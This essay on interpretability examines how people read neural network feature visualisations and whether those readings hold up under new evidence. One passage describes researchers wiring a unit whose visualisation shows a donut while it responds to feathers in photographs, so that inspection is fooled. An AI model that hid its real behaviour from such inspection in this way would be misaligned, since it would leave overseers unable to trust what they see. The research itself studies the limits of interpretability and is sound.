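# Whether people's readings of neural network feature visualisations are stable or revisable

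## The images and what it means to read one

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A computer generates a picture to which one chosen part of a network responds strongly. An analyst, who may be a specialist or a beginner, then looks at the picture and says what that part responds to, such as dog heads, curved edges or a shade of red. That statement is a reading. Analysts also read other pictures, including the coloured heatmaps that mark which regions of a photograph influenced a network's answer.

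A reading is a person's interpretation of a computed image, and people differ over what they see and sometimes change their minds. An analyst might keep a reading despite all later evidence, rightly or wrongly, or drop it at the first odd example. The outcome depends partly on the analyst and partly on how strong a claim the reading makes, and "this detects dog heads" is a stronger claim than it seems.

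### Units and activations

An image network is a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and changes the result to zero if it is negative. The final number is the neuron's activation, written ReLU(Wx + b), where x stands for the incoming numbers, W for the weights, b for the constant and ReLU for the rule that changes negative results to zero. Saying that a neuron responds to curves means only that its activation is high for images with curves in them and low for most others.

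A convolutional network, the type used in most of the early work, applies one set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations. Researchers call this grid a channel and often average over it to get a single number. The word "unit" covers both neurons and channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends the term to any function that turns the network's input into one number, including combinations of neurons.

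### From noise to a picture

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert gave the classic account of the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill. Erhan and colleagues had introduced the core idea in 2009. The 2017 article showed how to make legible pictures by fairly simple means and included one for every channel of GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), a network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

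Feature visualisation adjusts an image while the network's weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. It starts with random noise. The computer feeds the image into the network, records the activation of the chosen unit, and calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower that activation. Together, these values form the gradient. The computer then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process with the new image. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 such steps.

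Left to itself, this doesn't work very well. The image fills up with fine, meaningless speckle that nevertheless excites the unit a great deal. Researchers therefore ask for an image that does two things at once:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation when the network receives image x. This term alone rewards any image that excites the unit, including speckle. The regulariser, R(x), grows as the image becomes less natural in some respect the researcher chooses. *SALVE* (2025), for example, penalises large pixel values and total variation, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ, so R(x) is much higher for speckle than for smooth areas. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes the factor λ in its version of the formula as balancing the two terms. If λ is zero, the speckle returns, and if it is very high,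 the best image is nearly blank for any unit. "Argmax" means the image for which the bracket is largest, though a real search only finds a good candidate, and different starting noise can produce a different picture.

Researchers can constrain the image without a penalty term. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it slightly and rotated it by up to five degrees at each optimisation step, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up. Whatever its form, the constraint comes from the researcher rather than the network, and it affects what an analyst can find in the image.

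The finished image also usually activates the unit much more strongly than any natural photograph does, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Don't trust your eyes*.

### Pictures of a unit and pictures of one image

An easier way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, which are called dataset examples. But photographs also show things the unit doesn't respond to, so the dataset examples for a unit that responds to branches will include many birds. *Feature Visualization* defends optimisation on the ground that it separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that retrieving photographs depends on a finite collection and on the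 researcher's choice of cut-off, while optimisation can produce images unlike anything in nature. In practice, photographs may well be the better guide. In an experiment by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, people predicted a unit's behaviour correctly 92% of the time from photographs and 82% of the time from synthetic images.

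Both sorts of picture concern a unit in general. A saliency map is instead a heatmap over a single photograph, marking the regions that mattered to the network's output according to some method of calculation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented both approaches, with an artificial image to represent a whole class and a map of the areas in a given photograph that counted towards the class.

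An activation map also describes one image, but it shows where a unit responded, without reference to the output. It is made from a grid of activations that is coarser than the image. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) enlarges a 64 × 64 grid to cover a 128 × 128 image and overlays it in colour. The result looks much like a saliency map. The names add to the confusion, because the "class activation maps" in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) mark the regions behind a prediction and are therefore saliency maps.

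An activation map shows where a feature is active, but it can mislead about the cause, which may be elsewhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and mixes information among them. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", had its highest activation on a patch of background floor. They traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only if a frowning face was also present. In the layer where such displacement was most common, it affected about 14 of the first 100 features they inspected.

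### Units that respond to several things

A unit is easiest to read when it responds to one kind of thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, a later Distill essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that this isn't due to a subtle resemblance between cats and cars, because the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by spreading each thing over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several things.

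Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder converts one layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers and sets all but a few of them to zero. Its decoder then reconstructs the original activations from those few. Because so few entries can be nonzero at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern. Researchers call each entry a feature, and it corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A feature has an activation like any other unit, so the formula above applies to it unchanged.

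Features seem easier to label than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the authors and 16 people from outside the field rated neurons and features without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features more interpretable at every layer. One feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. These ratings show that a pattern made sense to the rater, who could still be wrong about it.

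Current studies tend to show participants several kinds of image together. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, gave participants one synthetic image, nine highly activating photographs and nine matching heatmaps for each sparse autoencoder feature. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. In medicine, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, optimised images for the tissue and cancer classes of a pathology network and asked four pathologists to name the class each image showed. They caution that such images depend on the model, the layer and the optimisation settings, and should not be treated as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

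### Three claims in one reading

When an analyst looks at a feature visualisation and says, "That's a dog's head," the remark may describe only how the picture looks. It may also be a claim about the unit's response (which images raise its activation) or its role (how its activation affects the rest of the network and the network's answer). These claims are easily confused because the same words can express all three.

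*Feature Visualization* contains a good test case, unit 143 in layer mixed4a. The ordinary optimised image has both eyes and only downward-curving edges, and in isolation it suggests the top of a dog's head. This is a fair description of the picture. It rests only on how the picture looks, so nothing learned later about the network could make it false.

A picture that looks like a dog's head does not show whether the unit responds to dog heads, because it is a single input out of an enormous number. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the researchers widened their reading from dog heads to fur texture. Because the pressure to differ can itself introduce artefacts, they also checked dataset examples. The photographs that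 activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. An analyst who learns about the spoon can still correctly see a dog's head in the first picture, but would need to justify continuing to claim that the unit detects dog heads.

A unit's feature visualisation can show something completely different from what the unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit whose visualisation shows a donut although it responds to feathers in natural photographs. They wired together an existing donut unit, an existing feather unit and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The new unit copies the donut unit when the input is synthetic and the feather unit when it is a photograph. They manipulated an entire final layer in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The result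 shows that a visualisation alone doesn't prove what a unit responds to, but because the network was deliberately altered, it doesn't show how often ordinary networks come near such a mismatch.

Dataset examples are better evidence of what a feature responds to, but they can leave unclear which part of the image matters. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had a language model label features from the photographs that activated them most. They compared this method with one that activates the feature directly while the network receives a blank image, and examined the 300 features on which the two differed most. With heatmaps laid over the photographs, the labels named an animal for 125 of these features that the direct method had attributed to the background. One label described a bird on a branch where the direct method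 gave only branches and berries. The 300 features were chosen as the worst cases, and the labeller was a machine, but a human analyst with the same photographs would face the same ambiguity.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of features that had nearly identical top images and regions but stood for different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. To make the difference visible, they raise or lower one feature inside the network and turn the altered activations back into an image. They also tested how well a language model could use different kinds of evidence to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. For one network and a set of bird photographs, the model was correct 66.3% of the time with top images alone. Adding images with low activation, which are easy to obtain and show what the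 feature does not respond to, raised this to 73.0%. Adding the altered reconstructions as well raised it only to 74.8%.

Some units pass these tests. Olah and colleagues describe one in the same GoogLeNet network that appears to respond to dog heads in any pose. The optimised image and the dataset examples both support this reading, and they also propose testing it with a 3D model of a dog's head rendered from various angles. If all of that holds, the response claim is well supported.

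Knowing what a unit responds to still doesn't establish its role in the network. Its activation feeds into later layers through weights that can be positive or negative, so a strong response may count for an answer or against it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is what it is sensitive to, and its projective field is its effect on what comes after. They argue that explaining a unit requires measuring both, because a highly active unit can inhibit the network's output, which its activation doesn't show.

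Olah and colleagues followed the weights and found one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other over several layers, and both then feed units that respond to heads facing either direction. A feature visualisation of a left-facing unit could show the left-facing head clearly without showing that the unit also suppresses its right-facing counterpart.

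Removing units is the other main source of evidence about their role. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested how well a network could still recognise a ski resort without a few units that detect snow, mountains, trees and houses. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy but severely reduces its accuracy on a subset of classes. If a dog-head unit has the role its picture suggests, the classes most affected by its removal should be mostly dogs.

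A correct reading of a unit's image might not reveal everything the unit does. Olah and colleagues traced a clean car detector in layer mixed4c and found that the next layer has no such unit, but spreads the car information over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. An analyst could read the image of one of these units as "dog's head" and be right about the image and mostly right about the response, without knowing that the unit also helps the network to recognise cars.

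## What it means for a reading to be stable, revisable or chosen

An analyst who labels a unit "dog head" and gives it the same label a year later has a stable reading in the everyday sense. The analyst may have looked at the picture again and come to the same view, ignored strong contrary evidence, or never been asked to reconsider. A study that measures one of these kinds of stability reveals little about the others, so it helps to give them separate names.

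### Five properties of a reading

Repeatability means that an analyst reads the same picture the same way on another occasion, and agreement means that different analysts read it the same way. Psychologists check their tests for both, calling them test-retest and inter-rater reliability. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied similar checks to the formulas used to grade saliency maps. They skipped test-retest reliability because a fixed calculation on a fixed network gives the same result every time. People are less predictable, so researchers have to measure an analyst's repeatability. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that a reliable measure can still be invalid. Similarly, everyone in a laboratory could answer "dog head" on every occasion and be wrong about the unit.

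Responsiveness is how far a reading shifts under new evidence, compared with how far it should. Persistence means keeping a reading after new evidence has outweighed the old, or after the old evidence has turned out to be worthless. Researchers can't observe either property until the evidence changes.

A reading is chosen, or voluntary, if the analyst could take it up or drop it at will while the evidence stays the same. A reading can be revisable without being chosen. Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that people must be able to revise their beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence, using the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. But the revision needn't be under their voluntary control, and Helton compares it to falling asleep or recognising a loved one's voice. An analyst who reads a visualisation as a dog head,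 then sees the unit respond to a patch of fur, may stop believing that reading without deciding to.

An analyst can choose a working label. Someone with 500 units to get through might write "dog head" in a spreadsheet and move on. In Helton's terms, this could be a supposition rather than a belief. Helton's view also implies that a person who could never give up "dog head" would not count as believing it, even if they sincerely asserted it and relied on it in their work. Helton accepts that consequence, though many people would call such a state a stubborn belief.

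The five properties do not always occur together, even in ordinary cases. For example, an analyst may have repeated a label for years because nothing has tested it. Their repeatability is perfect, but their responsiveness is unknown. On Helton's account, the label can still be a revisable belief if the analyst would revise it on meeting good evidence against it. Until that happens, an observer cannot distinguish this analyst from one who would keep the label regardless.

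Untested labels may be common in this field. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers rely too much on intuitions drawn from pictures, which can work like Rorschach inkblots and reinforce a researcher's biases. They recommend hypotheses that an experiment could refute, such as a prediction about which images a network will get wrong after researchers remove certain neurons. If a label survives such an experiment, its stability is partly justified.

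Suppose two analysts look at the same picture repeatedly for years, and one always says "dog head" while the other always says "fur". A study that measured only agreement between analysts would make these readings look unstable, although neither analyst ever changed their reading.

A third sort of analyst labels the same visualisation "friendly dog" in a good mood and "snarling wolf" in a bad one. The label changes for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so this isn't open-mindedness, and the same analyst might ignore a photograph that ought to change their mind.

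### Seeing a face without believing in it

An analyst might see a face in a feature visualisation, then learn from the dataset examples that the unit responds to pairs of round buttons. They would no longer believe that the unit detects faces, but they might still see the face.

Visual illusions often work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them appear unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* notes that the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Faces in everyday objects are a closer parallel. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people to rate from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face in various photographs. Objects that happened to resemble faces scored 6.27 on average, and similar objects without the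 resemblance scored 0.70. A high rating doesn't mean anyone mistook the object for a person. *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli* describes a consensus that people who see such patterns know they aren't real.

None of this work used pictures made from neural networks, but its findings probably apply to them too. This affects how questions should be worded. If an analyst answers "a face" to "What do you see?" both before and after learning about the buttons, that is not evidence that the analyst's belief about the unit resists revision. A picture's appearance can also change while the viewer's beliefs about it stay the same, as happens with the duck-rabbit drawing.

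### When a reading ought to move

Whether it is good for a reading to stay stable depends on what has happened between the analyst's two answers. If the picture, the network and the analyst's knowledge are all unchanged, the unit is no more likely to detect something else than it was before, so a different answer usually reflects something other than evidence, such as mood or carelessness. An analyst can also think harder about an old picture and notice something they had missed, which is a good reason to change the reading. If the evidence has turned against the first reading, it is a mistake to repeat it.

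Whether a reading is too stable also depends on how much the evidence has changed. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, observe that to call a belief less responsive than it should be, one must specify how much change the evidence warrants, which is rarely possible in everyday situations. They make an exception for evidence that proves entirely worthless. If an analyst's only reason for reading a unit as "dog head" was a picture, and the picture turns out to belong to another unit because somebody mixed up the files, the analyst's belief should return to what it was before they saw the picture.

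In their first experiment, students read two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones, and wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then told some of them that the cases were fictitious. Students who had read the cases favouring risk and were not told this later estimated that successful firefighters would make the risky choice 51.8 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Students who had read the same cases but knew they were fictitious still estimated a gap of 36.0 points, compared with 25.5 in a control group that never received the information about the firefighters' success. As far as the researchers could tell from interviews, the students had understood the correction.

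Anderson and colleagues are careful not to call this irrational in every individual case, though it plainly looks that way. A worthless example can remind someone of a real mechanism, or of good evidence they had overlooked. Someone whose theory already has support from several sources is often right to be suspicious of a challenge. But the two groups of students ended up with opposite beliefs from equally worthless evidence, so they can't both have been right.

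*Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) removed much of this ambiguity by using evidence of known strength. Participants had to work out the colour of one "truth ball" in a box that also held "noise balls", half blue and half yellow. They saw the colours of several balls drawn with replacement, then either saw another draw or learned that an earlier one had been a noise ball. Retractions changed beliefs about 50% less than new draws that should have changed them by exactly the same amount. The researchers attribute the gap to complexity, because a retraction can be interpreted only together with the draw it cancels. If the result carries over, telling an analyst to disregard a picture will change their reading less than showing them an equally strong picture that supports the opposite reading.

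### How far a reading should move

Bayes' rule gives a standard for the size of the change. The following example is invented. An analyst studying a unit gives the reading "dog head" a probability of 0.8 and the rival reading "fur" a probability of 0.2. They then see an image of fur with no head in it, and the image activates the unit strongly. Suppose that a dog-head unit would respond so strongly to this image with probability 0.1, and a fur unit with probability 0.7. These two numbers are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

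P(dog head | image) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36

The probability of "dog head" should therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.36, which makes "fur" the better reading. If the analyst says 0.7, they have moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

To put a number on the shortfall, it is convenient to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. The analyst began at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and reported ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, a shift of 0.54. The warranted shift is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods, ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95. Responsiveness is the reported shift divided by the warranted one:

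responsiveness = 0.54 / 1.95 ≈ 0.28

Other answers to the same image would give other scores:

| Reported probability of "dog head" | Shift towards "fur" in log-odds | Responsiveness | What the analyst did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.42 | Moved the wrong way |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Did not move |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.28 | Moved too little |
| 0.36 | 1.95 | 1 | Moved as far as the evidence warranted |
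| 0.1 | 3.58 | 1.84 | Moved too far |

The analyst who says 0.7 also shows persistence, because they still prefer "dog head" when the evidence favours "fur". But an analyst can persist while responding fully to the evidence. Someone who began at 0.99 should fall only to 0.93 after seeing the same image. If they do, their responsiveness is 1 and they are right to keep their label.

Log-odds are used because they give both analysts in that case the same warranted shift, 1.95, whereas in plain probability the shift is 0.44 for one and 0.06 for the other. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses plain probability, dividing a person's overshoot or undershoot by the warranted change. On that scale, the analyst who said 0.7 made 23% of the warranted move, compared with 28% in log-odds, so scores are comparable only between studies that use the same scale.

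When there is no new evidence, the warranted shift is zero, and the score is undefined because it divides by that shift. The relevant measure is then repeatability.

Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, calls this score the accuracy ratio. He gives typical values of 0.2 to 0.6 for people guessing which of two urns a sample of poker chips came from, when the urns held 70% and 30% of one colour. The report also includes an experiment by Andries Sanders with 60% and 40% urns. In that experiment, a surplus of five chips of one colour is about as strong evidence as the fur image, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 compared with 7. Average scores for such samples ran from 0.60 to 0.72, higher than the invented analyst's score.

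People sometimes revise their beliefs too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. Participants over-reacted to weak evidence, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as it was, and under-reacted to strong evidence. The switch came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The fur image's likelihood ratio is well above this, and their fitted curve implies a responsiveness of about 0.75 for it. An analyst who followed the curve would end up at about 0.48, close to undecided.

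Researchers have already applied Bayes' rule to how people read charts. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019) uses it as a standard for how far a chart should change its reader's beliefs. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020) sorts readers by whether they gave too much weight to their prior beliefs, gave too much to the data, or moved away from the data. The most common group was close to the Bayesian answer. However, a chart shows its evidence fairly openly, and it is much harder to determine how strong the evidence from a feature visualisation is.

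### What the score assumes

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on the likelihoods, which is probably its weakest point. A second analyst might reasonably argue that dog heads are covered in fur, so a dog-head unit would respond strongly to fur alone half the time. If the likelihood is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the probability of "dog head" should fall only from 0.8 to 0.74. The same answer of 0.7 is then an over-reaction, with a responsiveness of 1.6. A researcher therefore needs to know what a person thought each reading predicted before calling them stubborn, and should preferably ask before showing them the image.

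The score also counts every change in confidence as a response to the image. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants over-reacted to informative signals, but their reported log-odds also drifted back towards even. An analyst who ignored the fur image, and whose confidence faded from 0.8 to 0.7, would get the same 0.28 as one who gave it too little weight. Results also depend on how people are asked. For samples with a surplus of nine chips, Sanders's participants averaged 0.92 when they chose among bets and 0.62 when they stated odds aloud.

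Even when responsiveness really does differ from 1, the analyst hasn't always made an error. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) points out that some statisticians deliberately underweight prior beliefs to guard against a faulty model. If the analyst halved their starting log-odds and then gave the fur image full weight, their probability for "dog head" would fall to 0.22 and their responsiveness would be 1.36. An economist might call this neglect of prior information, but it could be sensible for someone who distrusts their first impression of an optimised image.

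Finally, the example allows only two readings, and both might be wrong. Suppose that the unit actually responds to a shade of brown, and that the next image is a wooden spoon, which activates it strongly. Suppose also that the probability of this result is 0.02 for a dog-head unit and 0.04 for a fur unit. The result is unlikely under both readings, but it is twice as likely under "fur", so Bayes' rule raises the probability of that reading from 0.64 to 0.78. An analyst who followed the rule perfectly would become more confident in a false reading because of an image that should have made them doubt it.

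Adding a third option, "something else", helps. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.1, the other two readings share the rest in the same proportion as before, and each image has a likelihood of 0.3 under it. Its probability then reaches 0.58 after the fur and the spoon. The 0.3 is somewhat arbitrary, however, because "something else" makes no definite prediction. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) distinguishes updating within a predefined model from checking a model against the data. A spoon that neither reading can explain is a reason to check the model. An analyst who responds by rejecting both labels and looking for a new one has reacted well to the evidence, but the two-reading score cannot reflect this.

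## Whether a reading is seen or inferred

One analyst may see a dog's head in a feature visualisation at once, while another may notice an eye and some fur and conclude that the picture probably shows a dog's head. Both give the same reading, but the first seems to have seen it and the second to have inferred it. This difference could affect how easily each of them gives it up. People can withdraw a conclusion when the grounds for it fail, but someone who has seen a face in a rock tends to keep seeing it.

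### Seeing and interpreting

The classic discussion of this difference is in part II, section xi of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein describes looking at a face and suddenly noticing that it resembles another. He sees the face differently although it hasn't changed, and he calls this experience "noticing an aspect". His best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing adapted from the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, in which the same two projections can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Seeing the drawing as a duck, or as a rabbit, is an example of seeing-as.

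Someone who switches from the duck to the rabbit might see something different, or might only interpret the same sight in a new way. Wittgenstein leans towards the first view. "To interpret is to think, to do something; seeing is a state," he writes. Someone who interprets forms a hypothesis that may prove false, but "I am seeing this as a rabbit" can no more be checked than "I am seeing bright red". He doesn't separate seeing and interpreting sharply, though. He says the flashing of an aspect seems half visual experience and half thought, and he warns readers not to assume they already know what a state of seeing is.

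On this account, an analyst who says "I see a dog's head here" reports a state, while one who says "this unit detects dog heads" offers a hypothesis. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. Wittgenstein imagines a textbook that prints the same line drawing in several places, described as a glass cube in one, an upturned open box in another and a wire frame in a third. Readers take their interpretation from the text and then see the drawing that way. Similarly, an analyst who has just read "dog head unit" might come to see a dog's head in the visualisation.

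Wittgenstein makes two more observations about stability. First, seeing an aspect is subject to the will. It makes sense to tell someone to see the drawing as a rabbit now, but not to see a leaf as green. People can also try and fail, and say that they can't see it yet. Second, a person may never have noticed that there was an alternative. Someone who has only ever seen a rabbit in the drawing will say "a rabbit" when asked what it is, not "I'm seeing it as a rabbit", though a bystander who knows the drawing could say that of them. Wittgenstein calls this the continuous seeing of an aspect, as opposed to its dawning.

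### An argument that readings persist

Wittgenstein's contrast suggests an argument about analysts, although he was not writing about anything like them:

1. Readings of feature visualisations begin as seeing-as.
2. People cannot unsee at will what they have seen in an ambiguous picture.
3. Therefore, readings of feature visualisations persist, even when the evidence has turned against them.

The claim about unseeing is the easiest to test, because psychologists have run many experiments on ambiguous pictures, though not on feature visualisations. The claim could mean that people cannot switch to a different aspect, or that they cannot go back to seeing no aspect. Dinishak distinguishes these cases in *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*. When the rabbit appears in the duck-rabbit, it replaces the duck. In a well-known puzzle picture of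 black splotches, a sniffing Dalmatian appears where the viewer had seen only splotches, so unseeing the dog would mean seeing only splotches again.

### Switching between aspects

*Seeing reversals in ambiguous images* (2014) describes an attempt to replicate Rock and Mitchener's 1992 finding that people see an ambiguous figure reverse only if they know it is ambiguous. If that were right, an analyst who didn't know a visualisation was ambiguous would keep seeing whatever they saw first. The researchers randomly assigned 190 people to an informed or an uninformed group and showed everyone 12 images, six of them ambiguous. The informed group was significantly more likely to see reversals, but some uninformed people saw them in most of the ambiguous images, and some informed people didn't see all six reverse.

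People do lose sight of the duck, often without any hint that they could. This refutes a strict version of the claim that they can't unsee it. It is weaker evidence about what people can do at will, since a figure may reverse without any effort from the viewer. But being told that this can happen helps, which suggests that searching for a second aspect does too.

However, nobody sees the duck and the rabbit at once. In *Gombrich and the Duck-Rabbit*, Briscoe (2018) defends the art historian Ernst Gombrich's view that the visual system settles on one consistent interpretation at a time. Gombrich thought that people could train themselves to switch faster but could never hold two conflicting interpretations together. He argued that, similarly, a viewer of a painting cannot see the flat canvas and the depicted battle horse at the same time. The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that canvas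 and horse are different interpretations but not incompatible ones, as duck and rabbit are. Briscoe largely sides with Gombrich about paintings.

Wollheim's distinction applies well to feature visualisations, whether or not he is right about paintings. "Dog head" and "fur" are rival hypotheses about what a unit responds to, but an analyst can see both the head and its fur in the picture at once. They can switch from one label to the other while still seeing the head. The duck-rabbit is a closer model for pictures in which one shape could be either of two objects, such as a curve that could be a snout or a jug handle.

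Analysts also think about pictures when they are no longer looking at them, and reversal may then be harder. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people can reverse an ambiguous figure that they only imagine. Chambers and Reisberg found evidence in 1985 that they can't, but Finke, Pinker and Farah found evidence in 1989 that they can. In the four experiments of *Mental images can be ambiguous*, Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues identified conditions under which people could reverse imagined versions of the duck-rabbit and a snail-elephant figure. Reversing the duck-rabbit involves reinterpreting its parts, so that the bill becomes ears, and also swapping front and back, because the two animals face opposite ways. People tended to report the new parts before the new direction, especially with imagined figures. An analyst who reconsiders a label from memory may therefore miss an alternative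 that they would see if they looked at the picture again.

### Going back to blotches

The Dalmatian picture is a Mooney image. Researchers usually make these by blurring a photograph and then turning every pixel either black or white. Shadows and the edges of objects then look alike, and many viewers can't tell what the picture shows, though they usually can after seeing the original photograph.

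Flounders, González-García and colleagues (2019), in *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, tested whether 18 people recognised 33 Mooney images of animals and manufactured objects before and after seeing the photographs the images came from. Each person saw each image six times before its photograph and six times after, and pressed a button each time to say whether they recognised it. The researchers counted an image as recognised if the person said yes at least four times out of six. On average, people recognised 34.0% of the images before seeing the photographs and 87.4% afterwards.

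Recognition did not improve over the six repetitions, so familiarity with the blotches alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain was also much smaller for six Mooney images that were followed by photographs of something else. To check that participants weren't just pressing "yes", the researchers had them name the contents aloud, and correct naming rose in the same way. Flounders and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that the effect can last for days, months or even a lifetime.

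This is the best support for the idea that people cannot unsee. One look changes how a picture appears, and the change lasts. But the experiment measured how people come to recognise a picture, and nobody asked them to try to lose that recognition. They might have managed to see only blotches for a moment by staring at one corner or turning the page upside down. Their recognition was also correct, and an analyst's persistence in a reading is a problem only when the reading is wrong.

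A single look at the original photograph doesn't always change a reading so much, either. In *MooneyMaker*, Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026) tested 30 students on Mooney images made from 54 photographs of objects, scenes and faces. They made the images with five automatic techniques, two of which deliberately disrupted the edges in the photograph. The students typed what they saw, watched each Mooney image fade into its photograph and back twice, and then described the Mooney images again. A language model scored how close each answer was in meaning to the correct label, with 1 for an identical word. For a Mooney image of a waterfall, one student first wrote "plants" (0.35) and later "river" (0.57).

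Answers improved with all five techniques, but the task stayed difficult. Even after seeing the photographs, the students did worse on the images with disrupted edges than they had on the other images beforehand. The effect also varied greatly between images. Reining and colleagues were testing software that makes images in bulk, whereas researchers have often picked Mooney images by hand, so selection may explain some of the striking effects in older work. Feature visualisations are also generated automatically, and nobody has selected them for suddenly becoming clear.

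The effect also depends on the viewer. In *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) compared eight adults at Stanford University with nine Pirahã adults, members of a hunter-gatherer people in the Amazon who rarely see modern visual media. The researchers made ten two-tone images from photographs of animals and people familiar to the Pirahã. Participants were first asked to point to an eye or a person in the two-tone image. If they failed, they were asked to point to it in the photograph, then tried the two-tone image again with the photograph beside it.

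The Americans found the target in the two-tone image without help in 72.5% of trials and the Pirahã in 22.5%, though the Pirahã located it in 90.3% of the photographs. In trials where people had failed at first but understood the photograph, the Americans then succeeded with the two-tone image every time and the Pirahã only 31.6% of the time. Two of the Pirahã never succeeded in such a trial, and one success with a two-tone image didn't reliably lead to others. The Americans might have just pointed to the same spot on both cards, so the researchers cropped the cards differently for another ten students, who still succeeded in 94.2% of such trials.

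Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to experience with visual symbols, though the percentages are rough because one group had only nine people. Wittgenstein had made a similar point about concepts. He held that only someone who already knows the shapes of ducks and rabbits can see those aspects, and that seeing some aspects requires having mastered a technique. Feature visualisations are strange pictures, full of repeated eyes and melting textures. A beginner may see nothing definite in them, even with the relevant photographs alongside, and would then have no seen aspect to be stuck with.

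### When the first guess is wrong

Research on blurred pictures comes closer to the worrying case, in which an early mistake makes it harder to recognise what is really there. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of the best-known experiment, by Bruner and Potter (1964). Viewers watched eight colour slides come gradually into focus. The slides began at one of three levels of blur and took 13, 35 or 122 seconds to reach the same final focus, which was still slightly blurred. The more blurred a slide had been at the start, the less likely viewers were to identify it at the end.

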